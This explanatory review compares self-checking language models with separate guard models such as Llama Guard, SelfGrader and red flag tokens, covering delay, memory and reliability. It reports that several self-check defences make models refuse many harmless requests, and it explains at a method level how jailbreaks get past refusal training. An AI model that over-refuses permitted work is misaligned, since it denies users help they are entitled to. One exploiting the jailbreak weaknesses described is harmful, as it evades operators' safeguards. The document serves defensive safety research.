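# Language models as their own safety classifiers: how self-checking compares with separate guard models in memory, delay and reliability

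## What is a self-checking model, and what is a separate guard model?

People will sometimes ask a public language model for help that its operator does not want it to give, such as help with a crime or a weapon. Operators therefore often screen requests and replies with a classifier, a program that labels each one safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. The classifier can be a guard model, which is a separate model with its own weights (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes). Alternatively, the main model, which writes the answers, can also act as the classifier. In this approach, called self-checking, the operator either asks the main model a further question about the text or reads a verdict from its internal computation. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a system from Alibaba, makes the same distinction using the terms "native" and "external" guardrails.

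A self-check could save memory and computing time because the main model is already loaded and has already processed the conversation. But a prompt that misleads the main model may also mislead its check.

### How a model reads and writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 models). Each token enters the network as a vector of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector using information from the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In the later layers, they contain a good deal of information about the meaning of the passage so far, so it may be possible to recover a safety verdict from them.

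At the end of the stack the model computes one number, a logit, for every item in the vocabulary. A standard formula (softmax) converts the logits into probabilities, and the software picks the next token accordingly. Logits also make a ready-made classifier. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, describes a guard model with 3 billion parameters (individual weights) that receives a yes/no question about a text, for instance whether it promotes physical violence. The software ignores every logit except those for "yes" and "no" and computes

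score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no)).

If the two logits are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88. The operator decides how high a score must be before the system blocks the text.

A language model first reads the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. It then writes the reply one token at a time, a phase called decoding, and each token requires another pass through the network. To avoid processing the entire conversation again at every step, the serving software stores two vectors per token from each layer, called keys and values, in a KV cache. The cache can be reused only with the weights that produced it, and only for text that begins in exactly the same way, so a guard model with different weights has to prefill the conversation from the start. The main model can continue from its own cache, provided the safety question comes after the conversation.

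### Where a check can sit

Meta released the guard model Llama Guard in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the model with an exchange in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The exchange also shows why the position of a check matters.

A check on the prompt runs before the main model writes anything, and it would let the tiger question pass. Blocking a prompt at this point saves the computation needed to generate a reply, but the classifier has to predict what that reply would have been. The main model would refuse some alarming prompts or answer them with sound safety advice, and it would answer some innocent prompts badly.

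A check on the finished reply can take the suggestion of theft into account. According to Meta's description of the latest Llama Guard, reproduced by NVIDIA, which hosts the model, filtering replies gives the main model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely and blocks only replies that are themselves unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts cut safety violations more than filtering replies did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

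However, many products show the reply as the model writes it. A verdict on the finished text arrives after the user has read it, as *PGuard* points out. The operator must either hold the text back until it is complete or check the partial reply. In the tiger example, the opening words send the user to the zoo and are harmless, and the verdict changes only with the next two words. A check on partial replies therefore has to run repeatedly as the text grows. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, advertised its guard model Qwen3Guard as real-time safety for streamed tokens.

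*SoK*, a 2025 survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues, similarly sorts defences into those that act before, during and after the main model's run. Its middle group includes checks on partial replies, but also methods that inspect the main model's internal features while it is still reading the prompt.

### Why refusals are not enough

Developers train main models to refuse harmful requests, but this training doesn't always hold, so a further check can still help. Refusal training makes a refusal very likely when a prompt resembles the harmful prompts in the training data, but it generally leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that the model was trained to refuse. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's task as a search over all possible prompts for one that maximises the chance of a harmful reply. They cite two weaknesses that help such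 searches succeed: some prompts lie far outside what the safety training covered, and the safety objective sometimes conflicts with the model's capabilities.

The attacker can also retry a prompt that failed, and it may work the next time because the model's output is partly random. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Retrying also helps against a system with a check, but each attempt then succeeds only if the check allows the exchange and the reply is still harmful.

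Anthropic's Fable 5 is a recent case of a developer adding a classifier where refusals had fallen short. The model returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

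### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a separate guard model that Meta made by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, which means training it further on a narrow task, so that the next token it writes is a verdict. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 systems for screening traffic, calls it the canonical first-generation example.

Its input has four parts: an instruction stating whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions of what each one forbids and permits, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In the original version, each verdict is a single token, so the probability of the first token also serves as a continuous score, much as in Shieldstral. A later version needs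 only 20 tokens from its vocabulary for its output, according to *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024).

The 2023 taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had collected and had an internal Llama model write both compliant and refusing replies. Meta's red team, staff who specialise in provoking failures, then labelled the results. Roughly half of the 13,997 examples were safe. Three quarters of the full set were used for training, which is a small number by the standards of the field.

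During training, the researchers sometimes deleted from the list all the categories that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". They also deleted irrelevant categories at random and shuffled the numbering. This teaches the model to use the list it is given, when it might otherwise have memorised one fixed idea of harm. An operator can then drop or reword a category by editing the input.

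Llama Guard checks both prompts and replies, but the two checks take different inputs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to leave out the assistant's reply when they check a prompt, and to include the prompt when they check a reply, because a reply can be hard to judge on its own. When Llama Guard checks a reply, it is an exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the prompt that produced it.

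The line has grown with Meta's main models. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark from August 2026, lists these text versions:

| Version | Year | Base model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 billion |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| Llama Guard 3, small | 2024 | Llama 3.2 | 1 billion |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 | 12 billion |

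Version 3 also comes in an 11-billion-parameter form for images and a compressed 440 MB form for phones. By that version, the taxonomy had grown to 14 categories, including defamation, privacy, elections and code interpreter abuse. Version 4 handles text and images together. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model whose expert layers each contain sixteen specialised sub-networks, a router that chooses among them, and one shared sub-network that every token uses. Meta removed the router and the sixteen specialised sub-networks, then fine-tuned the remaining 12 billion parameters as a classifier. Meta describes version 4 as its latest safeguard model, and *TRACE* lists nothing newer from the family.

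### The arrangements

The simplest self-check is a second call to the main model. The operator sends the prompt or the exchange back with an instruction to judge it, then uses the answer or its logits like a guard model's output. This requires no new weights, but it uses a large model for a job that a small one might do. Waibl and colleagues test a similar setup, using general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, all with the same prompt. Those models judged texts from a test set rather than their own conversations, so the results apply only partly to self-checks.

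A main model can also flag harmful text while it writes. Developers add a special "red flag" token to its vocabulary and train the model to emit it when its own text turns harmful. The serving software stops the reply when the token appears and hides the token from the user. The check happens during the decoding already needed to write the reply, but it depends on the model's choice of next token, which jailbreaks are designed to influence.

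Reading the activations avoids that dependence on the written output. The smallest version is a probe, a very small classifier trained on the main model's activations and often little more than a weighted sum. *PGuard* describes a more elaborate version that mixes the activations of several layers at each token and computes a risk score for each category of harm. The mixing weights are learned and differ from position to position. It runs during both prefill and decoding, without changing the main model's weights or output. The simplest variant scores each position without carrying information forward from earlier ones. Other variants keep a running summary, so evidence can build up over several sentences.

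A related design adds an adapter to the main model so that it can also act as a classifier. The adapter, often a type called LoRA, is a small set of extra weights that can be switched on for classification and leaves the original weights unchanged. Probes and adapters both need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its main model through an API usually cannot build either.

A separate guard model needs only the text it checks. Fedorov and colleagues note that it need not share its architecture or weights with the model it protects. Current guards range from 0.6 billion parameters, in the smallest Qwen3Guard, to 20 billion, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-based guard. Some developers train classifiers only for their own models, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers.

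Finally, an operator can combine methods, usually in a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. *PGuard* supports this setup. Its activation-based scores cover all traffic, and a separate guard that reasons about each case receives only the flagged content.

### How to measure a check

A classifier's true positive rate, also called recall or detection rate, is the share of harmful items that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Changing the threshold to catch more harmful items also tends to flag more harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1.

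Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the data, and here test results can mislead. Take a check with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Apply it first to a balanced test set, then to a day's traffic of a million requests, of which, by assumption, one in a thousand is harmful:

| | Balanced test set | One day of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
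| Harmless items | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmful items flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless items flagged | 10 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Both columns describe the same classifier. On live traffic, it flags about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one. If the operator blocks every flagged request, nearly ten thousand harmless ones go unanswered each day.

Published false positive rates are often above 1%. On Meta's internal English test set, Fedorov and colleagues measured rates of 4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 9% for the 1-billion-parameter version. A 4% rate would produce almost 40,000 false alarms in the day. The true figure could be lower, since harmless items in safety test sets tend to be harder to tell apart from harmful ones than everyday questions are. For Llama Guard 4, the description that NVIDIA reproduces lists recall between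 41% and 69% and false positive rates between 3% and 11%, across test sets of English text, other languages and images.

F1 is still useful for ranking classifiers on the same data, and newer guards score higher on it than Llama Guard. *RealGuard* (2026) averages F1 over several sets of model replies and reports 64.4% for Llama Guard 4, 81.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in its strict setting, and 79.2% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

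AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless items without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. But the area includes thresholds nobody would use in practice, so two classifiers with equal AUROC can differ a lot in how many harmful items they catch at a false positive rate of 1%. That difference matters more than AUROC to an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless.

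The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer through the whole system to the user. Wang and colleagues report it separately from the share of attacks that get past the check, because the main model may still refuse an attack that the check let through. The rate also depends on whether the two layers fail on the same prompts. Suppose the main model gives a harmful answer to 20 of 100 attack prompts, and the check misses 30 of the 100. If the failures are independent, about 6 attacks succeed. If the failures are correlated, so that all 20 prompts that produce a harmful answer are among the 30 the check misses, then 20 attacks succeed and the check stops only attacks that the main model would have refused anyway.

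## Can a model recognise harmful text when it is asked in a separate call?

A second call to the main model helps only if the model can recognise harm that it failed to refuse. In most published tests it can, often by a wide margin. The margin depends heavily on how the operator words the question, and wording that catches more attacks can also block many harmless requests.

### The first tests

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of the method. The main model first answers the user's prompt. The software then pastes the reply into a new prompt, which asks whether the text contains harmful content and tells the model to answer "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful". This second prompt can go to another instance of the same model. It doesn't include the user's request, which keeps most of a jailbreak's wording away from the check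 but also removes context that Llama Guard, for example, gets when it judges a reply.

The researchers tried the method on GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each. They obtained the harmful replies with modified prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama 2 sometimes sounded compliant without writing anything harmful, so they picked out its explicitly harmful replies by hand. They also sorted the verdicts by hand, because Llama 2 didn't always give one of the two permitted answers.

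The position of the question turned out to matter a great deal for Llama 2:

| Checking model | Model that wrote the replies | Accuracy, question before text | Accuracy, question after text | False positives, before | False positives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
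| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, because every combination already caught at least 96% of the harmful replies. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged even a reply about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which reading the word "harmful" first makes a model too likely to flag the text that follows.

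The paper's main claim is that the method cuts attack success to "virtually 0". With the question last, each model caught 49 of its own 50 harmful replies (98%). One miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.05% to 10.6% (the exact 95% confidence interval). Even at a 2% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss grows as attackers retry. The test was also easier because the hand-picked replies left out the borderline cases where a classifier is most likely to fail.

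Later results were much less favourable. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method, under the name Self-Examination, against seven kinds of jailbreak. Average attack success fell from 74% to 25% on Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 29% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 57% to 7% on Llama 3.1 8B. One kind of jailbreak still succeeded 86% of the time on Gemma 2. These rates count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so they overstate the harm somewhat. But GPT-4o also rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the averages with Self-Examination were 1.67, 2.10 and 1.18 for the three models, so some harmful replies were still getting through.

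### Why a model may recognise what it fails to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request, its training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, and a jailbreak can exploit that conflict. The same jailbreak may have less effect when the model is asked in a separate call to judge the request, because following the operator's instruction then means giving a correct verdict.

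Ding and colleagues measured the difference on five open models from 2024. They had each model both judge and answer 500 prompts produced by ReNeLLM, a jailbreak method they chose for its high success rate.

| Model | Judged harmful | Answered safely | Judged harmful but answered harmfully | Judged harmless and answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 20.8% |
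| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 0.2% |

The last two columns add up to the attack success rate without a check. If the operator blocked every prompt that the model judged harmful, only the attacks in the last column would still succeed. For Qwen2.5 7B, attack success would drop from 92.4% to 13.8%. The larger Llama and Qwen models were much better at judging prompts than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama was worse at refusing them.

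All 500 prompts in this table were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would score 100% in the first column and be useless as a check. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two effects. A "safety shift" makes a model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. "Harmfulness discrimination" widens the difference between how likely it is to refuse each kind. Only discrimination makes the model a better classifier, since an operator can get the effect of a shift by lowering the blocking threshold.

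Their own experiments mostly concern models that read images as well as text. They asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to choose between two digits, one for complying with a request and the other for refusing, and computed the probability of refusal from the logits. They asked twice with the digits swapped, to cancel any preference for one digit. The model refused slightly more often when judging than when answering, and the difference grew when the researchers added defences such as safety reminders. Across defences, success at judging and success at answering had a moderate rank correlation of 0.59, which rose to 0.64 when they required a refusal probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Part of the difference may therefore be a simple shift towards caution, although the rise in correlation is small.

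Ding and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. They took the final layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, compressed them to two dimensions, and fitted a boundary between plain harmful requests and harmless ones. Jailbreaks moved harmful requests towards the harmless side, and adding an instruction to judge the request moved them back. They also deleted tokens one at a time to find the fifteen that most influenced the output. When Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 were answering, these included 16% of the words of the underlying harmful request, compared with 33% when they were judging. Both results fit the idea that a judging instruction redirects the model to the harmful content, but neither shows that this redirection causes the better verdicts. Any added instruction would also change the activations to some extent.

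The gap is much smaller for harmful requests without a jailbreak. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took harmful prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, asked a model whether each was unsafe, let the same model answer it normally, and had an automated judge rate the answer. With Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 8B as examples, they report that the model recognised the harm but still gave a harmful answer for about 5% of the prompts. The corresponding figures in the table above are 26% to 79%, because those prompts came from a method built to defeat refusals. A second call can therefore help much more against jailbreaks than against plain harmful requests, most of which the model already refuses.

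An operator can also have the model check a request and answer it in the same call. Ding and colleagues' defence, SAGE, wraps the user's request in instructions to look for harmful content, including any concealed in an innocent-looking task, and then refuse or help. Average attack success fell to 5% on Gemma 2 and 1% on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Qwen2.5's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, fell only from 72% to 71%.

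The researchers also removed SAGE's rule for turning a verdict into a response, leaving only the analysis. On two of the hardest jailbreaks, the measured attack success rate against Gemma 2 rose from 0% to 87%. They conclude that recognising harmful text doesn't by itself make a model refuse. The 87% probably exaggerates the effect. For one of the two jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 86% but the average harm rating was only 1.16 out of 5, so many of the "successes" must have been harmless replies that lacked a standard refusal phrase.

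### Asking directly, or predicting a refusal

Tests that include harmless prompts show more clearly whether main models can tell harmful text from safe text. Yang and colleagues asked eight open models whether prompts from five public datasets were safe to answer, and required a structured verdict giving a risk label, a probability and a short reason. Average F1 ranged from 82.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 86.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. On the same data, the best of nine separate guards scored 85.6%, and Llama Guard 4 scored 74.6%. The eight general-purpose models had no special training as guards, and their scores can't be due only to indiscriminate caution. Size made little difference, with Qwen2.5 scoring 83.2% at 7 billion parameters and 84.9% at 72 billion.

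The researchers treat these scores as a ceiling for what a self-check can achieve, and their own method tries to get close to it without making the model write a verdict. Prefix Probing relies on the fact that a model tends to open its reply differently depending on the prompt. After a harmful prompt, "I'm sorry" becomes more likely, and after a harmless one, "Sure". The software appends several refusal openings and several agreement openings to the prompt, one at a time, and reads how probable the model considers each. It then computes

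score = average log-probability of refusal openings − average log-probability of agreement openings,

where each average is taken per token. If the refusal openings average −1.2 and the agreement openings −3.0, the score is 1.8. A score above a fixed threshold marks the prompt as harmful. The openings are short and follow the prompt directly, so the model can reuse its KV cache.

Obvious, hand-written openings work badly for some models. For Qwen3 8B, their average AUROC was 0.299, which is worse than chance. The researchers therefore search for openings automatically, using 30 harmful and 30 harmless instructions. The search extends candidate openings token by token and keeps those whose probability differs most between the two groups. Many of the resulting openings are fragments that nobody would write by hand, but they raised the AUROC for Qwen3 8B to 0.840.

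With these openings, Prefix Probing's F1 ranged from 78.6% to 86.1%. For Qwen2.5 72B, it did slightly better than asking directly (86.1% against 84.9%), so asking directly doesn't set a strict ceiling. For the two Qwen3 models, it did 6 to 7 points worse. It also trailed the best guard models on WildGuardTest, the only one of the five datasets that targets jailbreaks. Its three showcased versions scored 81% to 82% there, while Qwen3Guard 8B scored 89.7%. This weakness is to be expected, because Prefix Probing measures how the model is inclined to answer, and a successful jailbreak changes that inclination. Asking directly may still get the right verdict in such a case.

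### SelfGrader

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a direct question, but asks for a grade instead of a yes or no. By default, the main model itself grades the user's prompt before answering it.

The software first places the prompt inside an instruction to grade how malicious it is. The main experiments use a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 100, though the prompts printed in the paper use 0 to 9. The instruction lists ten categories of harm and gives sample questions with their grades. For example, a question about baking a chocolate cake gets 0, and one about blackmailing a colleague gets the top grade. The researchers call these samples anchors because they tie points on the scale to a particular safety policy. They had GPT-5 generate and filter candidates, then inspected the remaining ones by hand.

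The model then computes its logits for the next token, which should be the grade. The software keeps only the logits for the 101 number tokens and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula. It discards all but the 20 most probable grades and rescales those so that they sum to 1. The malicious score, *m*, is the average grade weighted by probability:

*m* = sum of (grade × probability of that grade).

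A second call asks the opposite question, how benign the prompt is, with its own anchors. The same steps give a benign score, *b*. The final score combines the two:

score = 0.5 × *m* + 0.5 × (100 − *b*).

The weight of 0.5 is a default that the operator can change. The system blocks the prompt if the score is above 50.

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless but contains an alarming verb. Suppose the model's probabilities on the malicious scale are 0.5 for grade 80, 0.3 for 60 and 0.2 for 20. Then *m* = 40 + 18 + 4 = 62. Taking only the most likely grade would have given 80 and discarded the model's uncertainty. On the benign scale, suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for 90, 0.2 for 80 and 0.1 for 60, so *b* = 63 + 16 + 6 = 85. The final score is 0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × (100 − 85) = 38.5, so the prompt passes, although the malicious score alone would have blocked it.

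The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee. With enough suitable anchors, the grade should, with high probability, differ from the ideal grade by no more than

label noise + scale mismatch + 100 × (error in inferring the policy + error of the model).

The multiplier makes this a loose bound on a 100-point scale. If the two errors in brackets add up to 0.1, the bound already allows a deviation of ten points. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

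The main experiment tested defences for Llama 3 8B against six kinds of jailbreak. Without a check, an average of 9.98% of attacks succeeded. Screening the prompts with Llama Guard lowered this to 9.20%, and SelfGrader lowered it to 0.11%. Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attack prompts, but Llama 3 must have been able to resist most of those anyway, because the success rate hardly changed. SelfGrader missed only 2.5% of the attack prompts overall, but it did worst on those in Bengali, missing 11.75%.

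The comparison with Llama Guard makes SelfGrader look somewhat better than it should, because the paper cites the original 2023 guard and its baselines don't include newer ones such as Qwen3Guard. Judging a method also requires its false positive rate as well as its attack success rate. QGuard, another method in the same test, stopped every attack but also blocked nearly 100% of harmless prompts. SelfGrader's false positive rate was 1.91%, and on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, it was 1.36%. Even the lower rate would mean about 13,600 blocked harmless requests a day in the earlier example of a million daily requests.

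Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Attack success | Attack prompts let through | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SelfGrader | 0.11% | 2.51% | 1.91% |
| Without anchors | 7.32% | 70.27% | 0.70% |
| Without the benign question | 0.05% | 1.16% | 29.26% |
| Without the malicious question | 8.08% | 48.47% | 0.17% |

Without anchors, the same model missed 70% of the attack prompts, so simply telling Llama 3 to grade harm doesn't reliably bring out whatever ability it has to recognise it. Without the benign question, the check caught slightly more attacks but blocked 29% of harmless prompts, which is what Long and colleagues call a safety shift. A finer scale also lowered the attack success rate, from 1.51% with two grades to 0.11% with 101, but going to 1,000 grades lowered it only to 0.08%.

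The researchers tested Llama 3, from 2024, and also Qwen3.5 9B, from 2026. Qwen3.5 gave very few harmful answers even without a check, and SelfGrader blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The two grading calls need far less extra memory than a separate guard model, and they took less than a second in the main experiment.

### What self-checks cost in ordinary use

A check that blocks harmless questions makes the main model less useful. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) measured this effect for eleven defences on small open models. Three of the defences have the main model examine the requests it receives or the replies it writes. Self-Exam is the reply check from *LLM Self Defense*. Self-Defend has the model check the request for harm in a separate call. Intention Analysis has the model identify the intention behind a request before responding.

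The results for Qwen2 7B show the trade-off. The first five columns give accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions) and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last two use XSTest, which includes both unsafe questions and safe ones that contain alarming words.

| Defence | GSM8K | IFEval | Health | Law | Maths | Unsafe questions answered | Safe questions fully refused |
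|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 54% | 49% | 31% | 56% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Self-Exam | 80% | 54% | 48% | 30% | 56% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| Self-Defend | 50% | 27% | 11% | 27% | 26% | 0.5% | 52.4% |
| Intention Analysis | 30% | 31% | 10% | 16% | 9% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama Guard | 80% | 54% | 15% | 10% | 56% | 14.0% | 8.4% |

Self-Exam preserved accuracy on all five benchmarks, but it reduced the share of unsafe questions answered by only one percentage point, while refusals of safe questions in XSTest nearly tripled. It did not reduce unsafe answers on Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. The test used plain unsafe questions, which the models already refused most of the time, so the results are less informative about jailbreaks.

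Self-Defend stopped nearly all unsafe answers but did the most damage to ordinary use. The damage varied widely between models. With Self-Defend, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K did not drop, while Mistral 7B's fell from 55% to 1%. Mistral also refused 68% of everyday requests from the Open Assistant dataset, up from 2% without Self-Defend. One possible reason is that Self-Defend looks for the word "No" as the sign that a request is harmless, so a model that words its verdict differently could block many ordinary questions.

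Intention Analysis reduced accuracy on every benchmark, including mathematics, which has almost no harmful content. Unlike the other two, it changes the prompt that produces the answer, so it can make the answer worse even when the model doesn't refuse.

A separate guard can also reduce a model's accuracy. Llama Guard barely changed scores on mathematics and instruction-following, but it cut accuracy on health and law to between 9% and 15% on all three models for which the study reports these benchmarks. Later versions of Llama Guard classify specialised medical and legal advice as a hazard, which may explain the pattern, though the study doesn't test this.

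The near-zero accuracy loss for Self-Exam conflicts with the earlier results of Ding and colleagues, in which the same method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 75% to 59%. In the 2026 study, the same model lost less than two points in each MMLU-Pro subject. The question sets differ, but the prompt may matter more. Ding and colleagues' prompt puts the question of whether the text describes harmful behaviour before the text itself, the order that gave Llama 2 most of its false alarms in 2023. With the same prompt, the MMLU score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, also fell, from 90% to 74%.

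## Can a model flag harm while it is still writing?

A separate call judges either the prompt or the finished reply. If the product streams its text, a verdict on the finished reply comes too late. *NExT-Guard* (2026) points out that a single unsafe token can be enough to expose harmful information. The operator can delete the text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it.

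Checking the reply as it grows reduces this exposure. It can also catch replies that begin harmlessly, such as the one that told a user who wanted to own a tiger to go to the zoo, and it saves the computation needed to finish the reply. But some harmful text can still reach the user. *ADTGuard* (2026), which gives each token written by Qwen3 8B a risk score, describes a reply in which the model supplies personalised taunts and presents them as light-hearted. The score rose as the taunts accumulated and first passed 0.5 at token 105 of 236. The software withheld that token and everything after it, but it had already released four of the suggested taunts.

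A check that runs during writing also has less evidence because, as *FreoStream* (2026) notes, it can't use the tokens that are still to come. A sentence that names a poison could lead to a recipe or to first-aid advice. A check that reacts to the first alarming word will interrupt harmless replies, and *NExT-Guard* reports that the streaming version of Qwen3Guard 8B tends to overreact to individual tokens. As a compromise, *SentGuard* (2026) holds text in a short buffer and judges the reply one sentence at a time. A check often needs only a small part of the reply. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a separate monitor came within 5% of full-reply performance after an average of 18% of the tokens.

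Most of these systems attach an extra classifier to the main model or run a separate one. But the main model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, so developers can train it to use one of those tokens as a warning.

### How developers train a red flag token

*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) introduces a red flag token, which the main model learns to predict when its own reply is harmful or about to become harmful. Users can't enter the token. The researchers repurposed an unused special token that the models in the study already had.

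Ordinary safety training teaches a model to replace a harmful answer with a refusal, which changes almost every token of the reply. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that such large changes tend to damage the model's other abilities. Their method adds one "red flag" token and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Even if a jailbreak gets the model to comply, the token can still mark the answer as harmful.

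The harmful training examples come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The researchers disabled the models' refusals and generated 32 harmful replies to each training prompt. They also included the models' original refusals and 5,000 ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset.

For each harmful reply, the training software draws a random position *i* from a geometric distribution, which favours early positions, and inserts the red flag token there. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The loss has three parts. In the formulas below, *x* is a harmful prompt, *y* is the harmful reply, *P* is the probability under the model in training, and *P*₀ is the probability under the original model.

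The first part is a cross-entropy term, which is large when the model gives the red flag token a low probability:

flag loss = − sum, for *j* from *k* to *i*, of log *P*(red flag | *x*, *y* before *j*).

At a single position, a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to this sum and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. The sum starts at a minimum position *k*, so developers can exclude the opening of the reply. The value of *k* was 16 tokens for the Mistral model and zero for the other two models.

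The second part covers the text after the red flag token. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a single token, KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀) is the sum of *P* × log(*P* / *P*₀) over the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models agree completely. The term is

after-flag loss = KL( *P*(*y* from *i* on | *x*, *y* before *i*, red flag) ‖ *P*₀(*y* from *i* on | *x*, *y* before *i*) ).

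This term penalises the new model for continuing differently from the original, which was never given a red flag token. The new model therefore learns to continue as if the token were not there, and the provider decides how to respond to the warning. Because the original model sets the target, the term doesn't make harmful text any more likely than before.

The third part applies the same comparison to a harmless prompt *x′* and its reply *y′*:

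benign loss = KL( *P*(*y′* | *x′*) ‖ *P*₀(*y′* | *x′*) ).

The original model almost never predicts the unused token, so this term also discourages red flags in harmless text. The total loss is

8 × benign loss + 1 × after-flag loss + 3 × flag loss.

Suppose a harmful reply has 200 tokens and the draw selects position 12. With *k* at zero, the flag loss trains the model to output the red flag token at every position up to the twelfth, including the position directly after the prompt. The after-flag loss applies to the rest of the reply.

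Requiring the token only at position *i* gave worse results. But the chosen version also partly trains the model to judge the prompt, because it requires a warning before the model has written anything. A harmful prompt can then raise the token's probability even when the model goes on to refuse. The minimum position *k* is meant to limit this.

### How the provider reads the warning

The red flag token can become much more likely than usual and still rarely appear, so a provider that waits for the model to write it may miss harmful text. If the token's probability is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the chance that it appears at least once is only 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before picking one, which would usually remove the red flag token.

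Xhonneux and colleagues therefore read the probability directly at each step and flag the reply if it ever exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.001 for Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 and at 0.01 for Mistral. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the average probability is about 0.000008, so even 0.001 is 128 times the average.

The alternative is to add a fixed number, called a bias, to the red flag token's logit before the softmax. The example below uses a vocabulary of three tokens and a bias of 5:

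| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit with bias | Probability with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "zoo" | 5 | 73.1% | 5 | 66.5% |
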